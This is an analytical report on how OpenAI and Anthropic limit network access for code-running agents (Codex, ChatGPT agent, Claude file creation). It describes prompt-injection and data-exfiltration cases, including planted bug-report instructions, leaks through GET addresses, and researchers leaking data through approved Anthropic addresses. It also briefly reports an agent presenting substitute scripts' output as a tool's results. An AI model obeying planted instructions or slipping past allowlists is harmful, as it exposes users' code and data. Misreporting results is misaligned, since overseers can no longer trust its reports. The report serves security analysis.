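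OpenAI relied first on training the model to refuse to develop malicious software, and on automated monitors that looked for requests to do so. Cutting off network access was a backstop. Even if the model complied with a request to attack someone, it couldn't carry out a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with requests until it stops working, or break into another computer step by step. Isolation didn't prevent the user from copying malicious code out of the container and running it elsewhere.

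OpenAI described Codex's possible mistakes more specifically than it had in 2023, when it mentioned "unintended side-effects" in Code Interpreter. Codex can write faulty or insecure code with or without network access. OpenAI warned that with access, it might also accidentally send enough requests to resemble a denial-of-service attack, or destroy data in a remote database. At the payroll company, for example, a test meant for a practice database might wipe the real one.

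OpenAI argued that an offline sandbox protected against prompt injection by blocking traffic in both directions. It kept the model from loading pages with planted instructions, which a connected model might come across while looking up documentation or the cause of an error. If planted instructions reached the model some other way, the sandbox would still stop it from sending the company's code to an outsider or damaging a remote database. OpenAI called this "a critical layer of defense".

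This layer couldn't stop a model from writing unsafe code. OpenAI's list of what a successful injection might do included adding a backdoor, a hidden way into the finished program. A model can weaken the payroll program's login check just as easily offline, and the developer would then have to notice the change in the diff. Matin (2025), in *Safety and security for code-executing agents*, a talk about his work on Codex at OpenAI, gave the related example of a model adding an unfamiliar package, or one whose name is a single character off, which the company might later run on a machine with far more privileges than the sandbox. He considered automated review useful but no substitute for human review.

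### The routes that stayed open

OpenAI wrote that with the network off, planted instructions could come only from the connected repository, its dependencies and the environment the user had configured. These sources are much narrower than the whole web, but each can contain a lot of text written by strangers.

A company's repository may include work by dozens of employees and contractors, and a public project accepts contributions from strangers. OpenAI also encourages developers to put instructions for Codex in repository files called AGENTS.md. OpenAI's published system message for codex-1, the standing instructions the model receives before every task, requires it to follow the AGENTS.md files that apply to the code it changes and to run every check they specify. The user's direct instructions take precedence in a conflict. These files are a convenient way to tell Codex how a company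 tests its software. But anyone who can edit them can direct the model with nearly as much authority as the user, so the company has to review changes to them as carefully as changes to the program.

Dependencies are harder to check. A project can include many libraries, some of which the developer didn't choose but other libraries require. The model may read the code and documentation of any of them while looking for a bug.

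Isolation did exclude text that arrived during the task. Once the connection closed, only the model could change the contents of the container. If a customer had reported the rounding error on the project's public GitHub page, Codex couldn't have opened the report. The developer would have had to copy the text into her request, which would at least have given her a chance to read it first.

The May design therefore protected the company's code from theft better than it protected the model from being deceived by planted text. Such text could reach the model in several ways, but the code was meant to leave only through the diff, the log and the model's answer, which went to the user. Matin told his audience that giving an agent its own isolated container and having it produce a pull request was "practically as safe as you can get".

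### The option of 3 June 2025

In its launch announcement, OpenAI presented the lack of internet access as a security measure, under the heading "Secure execution". It said Codex lacked image inputs and the ability to correct the agent mid-task, and it described plans for closer links with other programming tools, but it did not suggest that it would soon loosen this restriction.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the change in a post, which *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) reproduced the same day. He wrote that internet access was "off by default and there are complex tradeoffs", and advised people to read about the risks carefully and use it "when it makes sense".

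Users turn on internet access separately for each environment, which is the saved configuration for a project. The developer could leave the payroll program offline and give the code for the company's public website a connection. She can't match access to each task as easily, because once she turns it on for an environment, later tasks there also have it until she changes the setting, whether or not they need it.

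Turning access on leads to a choice of domains. OpenAI offers three presets:

- **None** starts with an empty allowlist, to which the user adds domains.
- **Common dependencies** allows a ready-made list of sites for downloading and building software, and the user can add others.
- **All (unrestricted)** allows every domain.

The user can also limit Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which blocks methods such as POST and DELETE. HEAD fetches information about a page without its contents, and OPTIONS checks which kinds of request a server accepts. These settings apply only to the agent phase, so the setup script still has full internet access.

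In the settings dialog, OpenAI warned users about prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, malware and vulnerabilities, and content with licence restrictions. The last is a legal risk, because the model might copy published code into the payroll program even though the code's licence forbids the company to use it that way. OpenAI advised users to allow only the domains and methods they needed, and always to review Codex's output and log.

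In the settings guide's example of the danger, a developer gives Codex a link to a bug report on GitHub and asks it to fix the problem. The report contains an instruction that leads Codex to send the project's latest change to an outside server. This can happen even when the developer does nothing unusual, because Codex's training encourages it to follow instructions closely. Matin used the same example a day or two after the launch. He said that training could make the model more suspicious, but that the most reliable control was for the system to block Codex from contacting that server at all.

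Either of OpenAI's new limits would have blocked the theft, because the server in the example is not on the Common dependencies list and the request uses POST. The theft works only if the user has allowed that server, most likely by choosing unrestricted access, and left all request methods open.

Subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Team (since renamed Business) plans could use the internet access option from 3 June. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI enhances agentic AI development with improvements to Codex* (2025) reports that Enterprise customers had to wait, and a summary of OpenAI's changelog in the user forum thread *Codex Updates* listed Enterprise access as "coming soon". OpenAI's later descriptions of the option mention no restriction by plan, but they don't say when Enterprise customers received it. In the meantime, the option and its risks were open to individual subscribers, who seldom have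 a security department to advise them, but not to large companies on the Enterprise plan.

In June, several users reported in another forum thread, *Codex missing internet access controls*, that the controls had disappeared when they tried to create new environments. One guessed that OpenAI was withdrawing the feature from Plus subscribers. Whatever the cause, the fault left access off, which is safer than leaving it on.

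The June update also helped developers who kept their tasks offline. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI raised the time limit for setup scripts from five minutes to ten. Developers could then install more software before the connection closed.

### Which protections lapse when a user turns access on

The May system card and the June settings guide only partly match. The table lists the dangers OpenAI described in May, the effect that cutting network access had on each, and what remains when a user turns access on.

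| Danger | With the network cut | With access on |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks Codex to attack a server | Codex can't reach the server | Training to refuse; monitoring of requests |
| Faulty code floods a server with requests | The requests fail | The allowlist, if it leaves that server out |
| Faulty code deletes remote data | Codex can't reach the data | The allowlist; the limit on request methods |
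| A web page contains planted instructions | Codex can't load the page | The allowlist; training to ignore such instructions |
| Planted instructions tell Codex to send code out | The connection fails | The allowlist; the limit on request methods; training |
| Planted instructions tell Codex to add a backdoor | No protection from the network setting | The same training and user review as before |

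A developer who needs one missing library can start with an empty allowlist, add the library's download site and limit the request methods. This keeps most of the protection of working offline. Unrestricted access with every method removes almost all of it, and reviewing the diff can't make up for the loss. Rejecting a bad change keeps it out of the codebase but doesn't undo the theft of code or restore a deleted database, though the log may show afterward what happened.

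The container also limits what an attacker can steal over the network. Codex can read only the files in its environment, so a successful theft should expose one project and not the developer's whole computer.

The default setting hardly matters for a user who wants Codex to attack a website, because that user can turn internet access on. In May, users couldn't switch off the container's isolation, so it would have stopped such an attack even if the model had agreed to it. From 3 June, OpenAI had to rely on the model's refusals and on its monitoring. The system card describes two monitors made for Codex, one for attempts to generate malware and the other for tasks that break OpenAI's policies. Both examine the user's requests. OpenAI didn't describe a monitor of the container's network traffic, though it may have had one.

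The June guide doesn't discuss this kind of misuse or accidental floods of requests, partly because OpenAI wrote it to warn customers about risks to their own projects. But the people most exposed to a denial-of-service attack are the owners of other websites, who can't control the setting and have no reason to read the guide.

The guide adds two dangers that the May card didn't connect with the network: Codex could bring malware or code with licence restrictions into the project. User review is a better safeguard against these, since the diff shows the unwanted code or at least the name of the package, but the user still needs some knowledge to recognize the problem.

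### The missing reassessment

OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised risk assessment in June. As of June 2026, OpenAI's web page for the May system card still had its original date and described each agent as running "with no internet access". A note at the top of the launch announcement mentions the June change, but the "Secure execution" passage further down still says the agent can't reach external websites.

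Altman had asked people to read about the risks carefully. They could read only the May card, which assessed Codex without internet access, and a page of warnings about internet access. OpenAI may well have reconsidered the risks internally. But the May card had relied on isolation to address three of its four risks, and OpenAI didn't tell the public how well it thought the other measures could address them without it.

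OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 15 September in its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), which covers GPT-5-Codex, a successor to codex-1. It now described the strict isolation of May as a cautious start that had reduced risks such as prompt injection while it collected early feedback. Users had told OpenAI they understood the risks and wanted to choose the level of access themselves. OpenAI gave the example of a dependency the user had forgotten to install, and said the choice was "necessary to unlock a number of use cases".

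The addendum gives a reason for the change but doesn't redo the May analysis. It repeats that a successful prompt injection could leak code, add a backdoor or destroy data. In discussing Codex on users' own machines, it also says that network calls and web search give attackers more openings. For the cloud version, it lists prompt injection, leaked credentials and licence restrictions as risks of internet access, and tells users to review outputs and keep to trusted domains and safe request methods. It omits the separate discussion of mistakes, including the possibility of an accidental flood of requests. Its discussion of harmful tasks covers only the model's training and no longer mentions that a networked agent could take part in an attack.

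OpenAI had, however, limited that part of the addendum to training and covered the sandbox elsewhere. It also reported additional monitoring for potential harm, which it was expanding to prepare for more capable models. The agent phase was still offline by default, and the addendum presents this as the safe baseline, to which users can add internet access.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) repeats the September passage on network access almost word for word. But GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, its category for models that could remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but couldn't rule it out.

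In May 2025, OpenAI judged codex-1 to be below that level but still counted its lack of network access as one of the protections against hacking. By February 2026, OpenAI had a model that might be much better at hacking, and users could connect it to "the internet at large" by changing a setting. OpenAI said it relied on several layers of safeguards to impede attackers. The argument for isolation as one of those layers was stronger than in May 2025, but OpenAI doesn't return to that argument in its passage on network access.

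### The common-dependencies list

For users who turn access on, the Common dependencies preset is the obvious compromise between an empty list and the open internet. Willison counted 71 domains on the preset's list at launch. It also had 71 in May 2026, although OpenAI had promised to keep it up to date as programming tools changed.

Many of the entries are what the name suggests, including PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript, crates.io for Rust, and the makers of several versions of Linux. Others are registries of ready-made containers, such as docker.io and quay.io. The list also includes the code-hosting sites GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and SourceForge, and the general domains of some large companies, such as oracle.com and azure.com (Microsoft's cloud business).

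A long list makes installations less likely to fail. If the payroll program combines Java with a website in JavaScript, installing its dependencies may involve half a dozen sites, some of which the developer has never heard of. With a shorter list, a developer who has watched several installations fail may give up and choose unrestricted access. But most projects use only a few of the 71 sites. A Python program doesn't need access to the sites for Ruby and Haskell, and a separate list for each language would have been nearly as convenient and considerably narrower.

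The more serious weakness is that outsiders can put content on many of these sites. Anyone with an account can publish code on GitHub, and the public package repositories distribute other people's software. The list therefore does little to keep out planted instructions and malicious packages. In OpenAI's example, the bug report with the hidden instruction is on GitHub, so the preset would let Codex read it and would stop only the outgoing request.

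It might not stop every outgoing request, however. Willison approved of the allowlist and the offline default, but he wrote that any of the 71 domains on the list "might turn out to host a surprise exfiltration vector", meaning a function of the site through which stolen data could leave. He didn't claim to have found one, but because of this doubt he also thought OpenAI's advice to restrict the request methods was wise.

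The limit on HTTP methods prevents much of the data theft that the allowlist alone would permit. Sites generally take uploads by POST or PUT, so a model limited to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests can't easily use a code-hosting site to store data it has taken. Data can still leave in the address of a GET request, but the preset allows requests only to listed sites, so an attacker would need to see the requests arriving at one of them. This is unlikely for a site like PyPI. For a company that rents out servers, it depends on whether the allowlist also covers the addresses the company gives its customers.

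OpenAI's guide doesn't explain whether an entry such as azure.com includes its subdomains. The cloud version probably doesn't use the exact matching that Codex uses on users' own machines. When pip installs a Python library, it normally downloads the files from a subdomain of pythonhosted.org. The list contains only the main domain, so exact matching would block these basic downloads, which the preset is meant to allow. On the other hand, the list has separate entries for microsoft.com and packages.microsoft.com, and the second would be redundant if the first included subdomains. A company that wants to use the preset for confidential code would need to test how it handles them.

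### The settings as of May 2026

The controls OpenAI described in May 2026 were essentially the same as those of June 2025. The agent phase was offline unless the user turned on internet access for that environment, the three presets were the same, and the limit on request methods was still optional. OpenAI also mentioned custom denylists, which block named sites and allow the rest, in the September addendum, but the guide to the cloud settings describes only allowlists.

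A developer who never opened the settings in 2026 therefore got much the same arrangement as on launch day, including its weakest point, the setup script. The guide defines "Off" as blocking internet access completely, but the script still runs with full access, and OpenAI describes no allowlist for it. What the payroll company installs during setup therefore matters even if it never gives the model internet access.

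## Restricted downloads in ChatGPT agent's terminal

Codex users could choose how much of the internet their code could reach, but OpenAI set the limit itself in ChatGPT agent, which it released on 17 July 2025. The agent could use a browser to log in to websites, fill in forms and buy things, while the programs it ran in its terminal could download only a few kinds of file.

### One model with several tools

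ChatGPT agent combined deep research with Operator and added a terminal, so one model could read the web, act on websites and run code in the same task. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the model worked on its own virtual computer. It used a visual browser to click and type on pages built for people, and a text browser to read large amounts of text quickly. It used the terminal to run code and to produce slides and spreadsheets. Connectors let it read accounts such as Gmail and GitHub, and it could query some services directly through their APIs.

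Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to forecast next year's salary bill and enter the total in the company's online planning system. The model can find the official inflation figures with the text browser, download them, combine them with the salary spreadsheet in the terminal and check the resulting chart in the visual browser. When it reaches the planning system, it asks the manager to take over the browser and log in. OpenAI said it did not collect or store what users typed while they were in control, so the model never saw the password. The model then fills in the form and asks permission to submit it.

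At launch, connectors could only supply information. A user who wanted the agent to send email as well as read it had to log in to the email site through the visual browser. The agent therefore acted on the outside world mostly through that browser.

### What the terminal could download

OpenAI wrote in the system card that the terminal could make only GET requests at launch. It could fetch only images and selected datasets, such as commonly used official government datasets, along with "associated information". OpenAI added that it might revisit the rule.

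OpenAI did not name the datasets or the sites that held them, although it had published all 71 domains in Codex's ready-made list. It also did not define "associated information", which may mean documents such as notes explaining a table's columns. It wrote that the restrictions included these limits, so there may have been others. OpenAI said it was withholding some details of its defences to avoid giving attackers a roadmap. That is a good reason to keep filters secret but a weaker one for withholding a list of permitted sites, because attackers could work out the list by trial and error and users needed it to plan their work.

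The rule did not mention software packages, so the terminal probably could not download the manager's missing forecasting library. A missing program can also lead to misrepresented results, which are worse than a crude forecast. When the biosecurity organization SecureBio tested the agent before launch, the model failed to install or run a specialized tool for generating protein sequences. It wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. OpenAI did not attribute the failed installation to the network rule, and o3 had misrepresented results in the same way after similar failures.

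The rule covered only requests from the terminal. Because all the tools shared one computer, the model could download a file with a browser and then process it in the terminal, a sequence that OpenAI advertised. In its launch announcement, OpenAI set no limit on which files a browser could fetch. The rule therefore did little to keep untrusted content away from the code, and mainly restricted what the code could send and to whom.

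### Why code got the tighter rule

OpenAI didn't explain why it let the browser submit forms but tightly restricted even downloads in the terminal. In its summary of risks and safeguards, it listed the terminal restrictions only as a defence against prompt injection. Two months earlier, it had said Codex's network block also protected against harmful user requests and mistakes by the model.

The most likely reasons for the restriction have to be inferred from how the tools work. A program can send data quickly and in large volumes, which was also a reason to keep the older sandbox offline. Programs are also harder for users to monitor, because their requests need not show up in the on-screen narration or the browser view that let users follow the agent's progress. When the model uses the browser, it looks at the page between clicks and has a chance to notice that something is wrong, which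 it can't do while a script is running.

The tight rule also did little to limit ChatGPT agent, which could do most of its online work through the browsers. Codex, by contrast, needed downloads to build and test software. OpenAI may have seen little reason to accept the extra risk of a looser rule.

These restrictions do little to protect small secrets. In an example on OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, a user asks the agent to check a calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. During its research, the agent finds a malicious comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile website. A reset code is short enough that the agent could type it into a form without using the terminal.

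### Why a read-only request can still leak data

Information can still get out under a GET limit, because the requested address can carry data. When someone uses a search engine, for instance, the search words are usually sent to the server in the web address, so the company that runs the search engine learns what the person was looking for even though the request only reads a page.

Any other text can be sent the same way. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker might trick a model into requesting a URL that contains private data, such as an email address or a document title. Websites commonly log the URLs that visitors request, so the attacker could read the data in the log. The user might not notice, because the request could happen in the background while the assistant loaded an image.

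Whether a GET request leaks data to an attacker therefore depends on who runs the server. ChatGPT agent's rule gave stronger protection for dataset downloads than for image downloads. A salary figure may end up in a national statistics office's logs, but the office is unlikely to be working with a thief. Anyone can set up a server that supplies images, however, and OpenAI did not say which sites the terminal could download them from. If OpenAI allowed every site, the rule did not prevent the kind of leak that the company described six months later.

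To prevent the leak, the proxy has to check the request's destination or address before forwarding it. OpenAI's unspecified monitors and filters may have done this. Checking that the file is really an image would be too late, because the proxy can examine the file only after the server has received the request and any data in its address.

Limiting destinations can fail because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. If a proxy checks only the first site, a request can start at a trusted address and end at an attacker's. OpenAI also worried that a strict list would produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them without thinking.

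In January 2026, OpenAI described a way to check the exact address instead of the site's reputation. An independent web crawler with no access to anyone's conversations builds an index of public addresses. An agent can automatically open any address in the index, because one that was already public independently of the conversation is much less likely to contain the user's secrets. If an address isn't in the index, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

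This is a better test for data theft than asking whether a request is read-only, but it can block harmless requests. Some statistics sites put the chosen years and regions in the address and create the file on demand. If nobody has published a link to the combination the manager needs, the address won't be in the index even though it contains nothing private.

OpenAI wrote that the safeguard covered ChatGPT and "agentic experiences", but did not say whether these included the agent's terminal. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* lists the Atlas browser and deep research among the products that use it. Willison encountered a similar check in ordinary ChatGPT that month. He asked the model to build an address containing extra text and download a file from it into the code sandbox. The download tool blocked the request because the address had not appeared in the conversation.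 He concluded that the tool was probably safe, though he wondered how it would fare against an experienced security researcher.

GET requests can also have side effects, because websites may ignore the convention that these requests only read data. Some mailing lists, for example, unsubscribe a person as soon as somebody opens a link. Most sites do follow the convention for orders and deletions, so it is odd that OpenAI did not count the terminal restrictions among its safeguards against mistakes.

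### Which safeguards acted on the terminal

OpenAI thought prompt injection could do more harm in ChatGPT agent than in its earlier products because it gave one model more tools. Deep research could read a malicious page and Operator could submit a form, but ChatGPT agent could do both while connected to the user's email and running code. Alongside the terminal rule, OpenAI used several other safeguards, most of them designed for the browser.

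The automated monitors and filters were the clearest exception. OpenAI wrote that it restricted the terminal's network requests in addition to using these monitors and filters, which it could update quickly when it learned of new attacks. It did not publish how often they caught an attack. It gave much more detail about a separate pair of monitors that checked all of the agent's traffic, including its calls to outside tools. Those looked for help with biological weapons, so they would not have stopped the theft of a salary spreadsheet.

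OpenAI also trained the model to ignore planted instructions. Its published tests of this training covered the two browsers but not the terminal, so they don't show how the model would have responded to instructions there, such as those in a program's output.

OpenAI trained the model to request the user's confirmation before completing an action that affected the outside world, such as a purchase or an email, whichever tool it was using. In tests, the model did so in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considered an underestimate, and in at least 99.9% of the cases that involved payments, high-stakes messages or changes to who could open a document. The terminal's GET limit already prevented code from taking most such actions. Code could still have leaked private data by including it in the address of a download, but this would have looked like reading, so the model probably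 would not have requested confirmation.

Watch mode turned on only when the model used the visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a bank or email account, so nothing the model did in the terminal could trigger it. While watch mode was on, the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. It stayed on for the rest of the task, so the pause may also have stopped later work in the terminal.

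OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory, its store of information from past conversations, so that an attacker couldn't use a planted instruction to extract anything from it. This protected users whichever tool the attacker tried to exploit, but it didn't protect the files and connected accounts that the task required, such as the manager's spreadsheet.

As of June 2026, OpenAI blocked certain websites in the agent's browser and connectors, but its help page did not mention the terminal when describing these blocks. Enterprise customers could export conversations for compliance checks, but the records left out individual actions on the virtual computer, so a company that suspected a leak could not have used them to find out which addresses an employee's agent had contacted.

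Few of these safeguards applied to code, so the terminal's security depended largely on the network rule. Despite that rule, a planted instruction could cause the agent to send data out through the browser. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that the agent's "overall risk profile is higher" even with its safeguards.

### Whether OpenAI revisited the rule

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change to the terminal rule while the product existed. As of June 2026, OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), had only two entries, one for the launch and one for the extension to Enterprise and Edu plans on 8 August 2025. The help page still listed a terminal "for executing supported commands" and included no new network rule. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, also described the terminal's network access as limited when GPT-5.1 was among ChatGPT's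 models.

This is weak evidence that the rule stayed the same. The index may have relied on the launch documents. OpenAI had also let ordinary ChatGPT's sandbox install packages without any announcement that Willison could find, so it could have loosened the restrictions on the agent's terminal without announcing it.

By September 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and its help page directed users to ChatGPT Work, an agent announced on 9 July. Willison called ChatGPT Work "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful". According to The AI Wire's summary, *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), he found that code in the hosted version could install software, copy projects from GitHub and contact outside services. By default, it appeared able to reach any domain.

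For a time the browser was the more restricted tool. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, Work's browser could not sign in to websites or make payments, and tasks that required either stopped. By the end of August, Willison found that the browser could hand control to the user to enter passwords, as ChatGPT agent's browser had done. He also noted that OpenAI had not explained how Work defended against prompt injection.

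## Package installation in Claude's file creation

Less than eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Anthropic gave Claude a sandbox where code could install libraries from public repositories but could not fetch a table from a statistics office. These limits were nearly the opposite of those on ChatGPT agent's terminal, which could download a government dataset but probably not a missing software library.

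Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) announced file creation on 9 September as a preview for the Max, Team and Enterprise plans. The feature reached Pro subscribers and the mobile apps on 29 September, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. It let Claude return finished Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files as well as text. Anthropic's hosted tool for developers still had no internet access.

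### Making a document by running code

If a finance manager asks Claude for a salary forecast as an Excel workbook, with three slides for the board, Claude writes programs, for example in Python or JavaScript, that fill in the cells, add working formulas and lay out the slides. The programs run in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the manager downloads the files or saves them to Google Drive.

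On launch day, Willison asked Claude to describe its container and checked its answers against the output of the commands it had run. The container used Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and already had pip and npm. Claude worked as root, the account that can change anything on the system, so it could install any software it could download.

Willison also gave Claude a spreadsheet and a screenshot of a published chart, and asked it to redraw the chart. The numbers looked right on the first attempt, but he had to ask three times before Claude turned the jagged lines into curves. He didn't hold this against the feature, because he had used Claude Sonnet 4 and expected the stronger Opus 4.1 to do better. He was more disappointed by the 30 MB upload limit, which was far below ChatGPT's.

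Root access inside the container does not give Claude control of the server underneath. Anthropic runs the containers with gVisor, software that puts an extra barrier between a container's programs and the server, and keeps the files only for the session. Most of the company's security work before launch went into protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another. These measures guard against a program that tries to break out of the container, but they can't stop one that sends a user's data, such as salaries, through a permitted connection.

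Anthropic named the feature "Upgraded file creation and analysis" and put it among the experimental settings. Willison thought this was a terrible name. He noticed that the announcement avoided the subject of code execution and mentioned internet access only at the end. A manager who turned the feature on for better spreadsheets could easily have missed that it also connected programs to the internet.

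### What the proxy let through

The container sent its web traffic through a proxy with a short allowlist, so Willison's pip installation worked but his requests to ordinary websites failed. A response from the proxy identified it as Envoy, a widely used open-source program. He later found the full allowlist on Anthropic's help page.

At launch the list had eleven domains. Three served Python packages, three served npm and two served Yarn, both package managers for JavaScript. The other three were github.com and two addresses at anthropic.com, one of them for the company's API, which lets other software use Claude.

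With this list, Claude can install a missing forecasting library during the task. The inflation figures are harder to get because the statistics office isn't on the list. Claude has to read them with its web fetch tool, which runs outside the container, and copy them in. According to Willison, that tool opens only addresses that the user entered or that came from search results an attacker couldn't influence. This makes it difficult for an attacker to plant text that gets Claude to leak the salaries by putting them in a web address.

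By November 2026, Anthropic had added three addresses for the programming language Rust and two for Ubuntu, bringing the total to sixteen. The Ubuntu servers supply complete programs as well as libraries, so Claude could install a wider range of software than at launch. The list was still less than a quarter as long as the ready-made one for Codex. Anthropic's list has separate entries for pythonhosted.org and files.pythonhosted.org, which suggests that each entry covers one exact host.

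### Four settings and their defaults

During the preview, turning on the feature seems to have turned on network access too. The description beside the switch warned that the feature gave Claude network access, and Willison's review mentions no separate control for it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported at the time that Team and Enterprise owners could turn the whole feature on or off for their organizations. Subscribers who didn't want network access could go back to the older analysis tool, which ran in the browser and couldn't be on at the same time as the new feature.

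On 21 October 2025, Anthropic made file creation generally available on paid plans and added network controls. As of November 2026, the owner of a Team or Enterprise organization can choose among four settings. The first turns off outbound network access, which leaves Claude with only the preinstalled software. The second allows access to what Anthropic labels package managers, which includes GitHub. The third also allows domains that the owner enters one at a time. The fourth, "All domains", allows access to every site except those on Anthropic's legal blocklist. For individual subscribers, Anthropic's help page describes only a switch that turns outbound access on or off.

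The default settings have changed along with the plans. *Anthropic's Claude convinced to exfiltrate private data*, a news report published soon after general availability, gives the defaults at that time. The later defaults come from Anthropic's help page as it stood in May and November 2026.

| Plan | Preview, September 2025 | After general availability, autumn 2025 | May and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
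| Free | No file creation | No file creation | Network on |
| Pro | Opt-in from 29 September, network included | Network on | Network on |
| Max | Opt-in, network included | Network on | Network on |
| Team | Opt-in, network included | Network off until an administrator acts | Conflicting statements |
| Enterprise | Opt-in, network included | Network off | Network off for new organizations |

A newer individual plan, Ultra, had the same default as Max in November 2026.

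Anthropic's help page gives conflicting defaults for the Team plan. In the list of plans, Anthropic states that network access is off by default for Team organizations and that owners can enable it. In the instructions for getting started, it states that Team organizations begin with network access on, limited to package managers. Both statements were on the page in May 2026 and were still there in November.

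The statements "off by default" and "package managers only" may date from different versions of the product. According to the news report from autumn 2025, access on Team plans was off at first but became active for everyone once an administrator enabled it. If enabling file creation also enabled package installation, the first statement described a Team organization before its owner acted and the second described it afterwards. But by May 2026 file creation was on by default for Team organizations, so this reading no longer reconciles the two. An owner has to check the setting to learn whether employees' conversations can reach the network from the sandbox.

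For individual subscribers, the change from opt-in to default matters more than the choice of settings. In September 2025, a user had to turn on an experimental setting that had a security warning next to it. By May 2026, new users on the Free plan had code execution and package installation by default, and might never have seen the warning.

Anthropic doesn't explain why it leaves network access on for individuals and off for new Enterprise customers. Large companies often want to review a connection before anyone uses it, and individuals may never discover a useful feature if it is off. But individuals are also less likely to know the setting exists, or to have anyone to ask about it.

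### Warnings and mitigations

Despite the allowlist, Anthropic warned in its announcement of the preview that internet access "may put your data at risk" and told users to monitor their chats closely. According to the help page, planted instructions could lead Claude to download and run malicious code, or to read private data from a connected source and send it out through the sandbox.

Anthropic listed its safeguards on the same page, and most of them limit damage or help users notice it. Claude summarizes its actions, which users can stop at any time and review afterwards. No two users share a sandbox. Anthropic limits how long tasks can run and containers can last to prevent what it calls loops of malicious activity, but sending out a salary spreadsheet would take only seconds. It also blocks individual subscribers from publicly sharing conversations that contain files Claude has made,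 so a shared link can't expose the spreadsheet.

The only listed safeguard aimed at prompt injection itself is a classifier, an automated filter that looks for injected instructions and stops Claude if it finds any. Anthropic says it also tested the feature by attacking it, but the help page gives no results for these tests or the classifier.

The page advises users to watch Claude and stop it if it uses data unexpectedly. Willison felt this unfairly passed the problem to users, though he wasn't sure what more Anthropic could do. Anthropic's later comparison of its products lists reliance on the user as not applicable to this container.

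By May 2026, the help page also advised organizations on network access. Anthropic wrote that Claude was "most powerful" with it and encouraged organizations that accepted the risk to allow trusted domains. It recommended that more cautious organizations start with the network off, as a final barrier in case the sandbox had a flaw or a prompt injection succeeded. That setting is stricter than the default for individual subscribers.

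Anthropic points out that Claude can leak only data it can reach in the conversation, whether from the user's prompt, a project or an active connection. The manager can therefore reduce the risk by first disconnecting the company's email account and then uploading only the columns needed for the forecast.

Anthropic seems to have separated code execution from sensitive data in a later product. In November 2026, it began letting some subscribers in the United States link their bank and investment accounts to Claude. Anthropic warns on its help page that Claude may not be able to run code or make Office files in a chat after it has used those accounts there. The page gives no reason, but the rule would keep bank records away from a sandbox with a network connection.

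### Why a short allowlist is not a closed door

The allowlist limits the code to eleven domains, but like the Codex preset, it includes sites where outsiders can publish, such as GitHub. A proxy that checks only the destination can't distinguish between downloading a library from GitHub and uploading salary data to it.

Willison found it interesting that Anthropic still warned about data theft after restricting network access so much. His best guess was that the company knew how many ways there might be to leak data through github.com. Limiting request methods, an option OpenAI offers for Codex, would block some of them, but Anthropic describes no such limit for file creation.

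The first widely reported leak came in October 2025. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that planted instructions could make Claude send private user data out through an approved Anthropic address.

According to SecurityWeek, Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October, four days after general availability, and Anthropic closed his report because it considered the flaw a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. That classification affects whether the researchers who train the model or the engineers who can restrict its network access are expected to fix the problem. Anthropic at first also repeated its advice to monitor Claude.

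After Rehberger published his findings, Anthropic told him that such flaws were in scope for its reporting programme and that it should not have closed the report, which it blamed on a process error. Neither news account describes a fix for the flaw. Rehberger suggested that Anthropic allow the sandbox to communicate only with the user's own account.

Less than three months after Rehberger's report, Anthropic released another product with the same kind of gap. Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant, became available to Max subscribers on 12 January 2026. Within days, The Decoder reported that researchers at PromptArmor had got data out through an approved Anthropic address, even when Cowork used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time.

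In its May 2026 engineering post, Anthropic called each entry on an allowlist a "capability grant", because approving a domain lets code use every function it can reach there. In Cowork, Anthropic's own proxy failed, although the third-party isolation software worked. The model's defences couldn't help either, because, according to Anthropic, the request contained nothing unusual for them to detect.

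This lesson also qualifies Anthropic's October 2025 claim that sandboxing meant a compromised Claude Code could not "phone home to an attacker's server", because attackers may not need their own server if an approved site will accept the data.

Anthropic says it fixed Cowork with the stricter proxy, which checks for the session's own credentials. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix for file creation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* also describes the new proxy as a change to Cowork. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether it made an equivalent change to file creation.

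As of November 2026, the API's address was still on the approved list for file creation. The gap may have been closed anyway, because a proxy can allow an address and still check the credentials of each request. But a company deciding whether to allow package installation can't tell from Anthropic's public documents whether it was.

### Claude Code on the web

In October 2025, Anthropic also released Claude Code on the web, its counterpart to Codex cloud tasks. A developer chooses a GitHub repository and describes a change, and Claude works on a copy of the code in a hosted sandbox. The launch announcement, *Claude Code on the web*, said that every task would run with network restrictions and that users could choose which domains the sandbox could contact. Willison noted that users could also select a completely locked-down environment.

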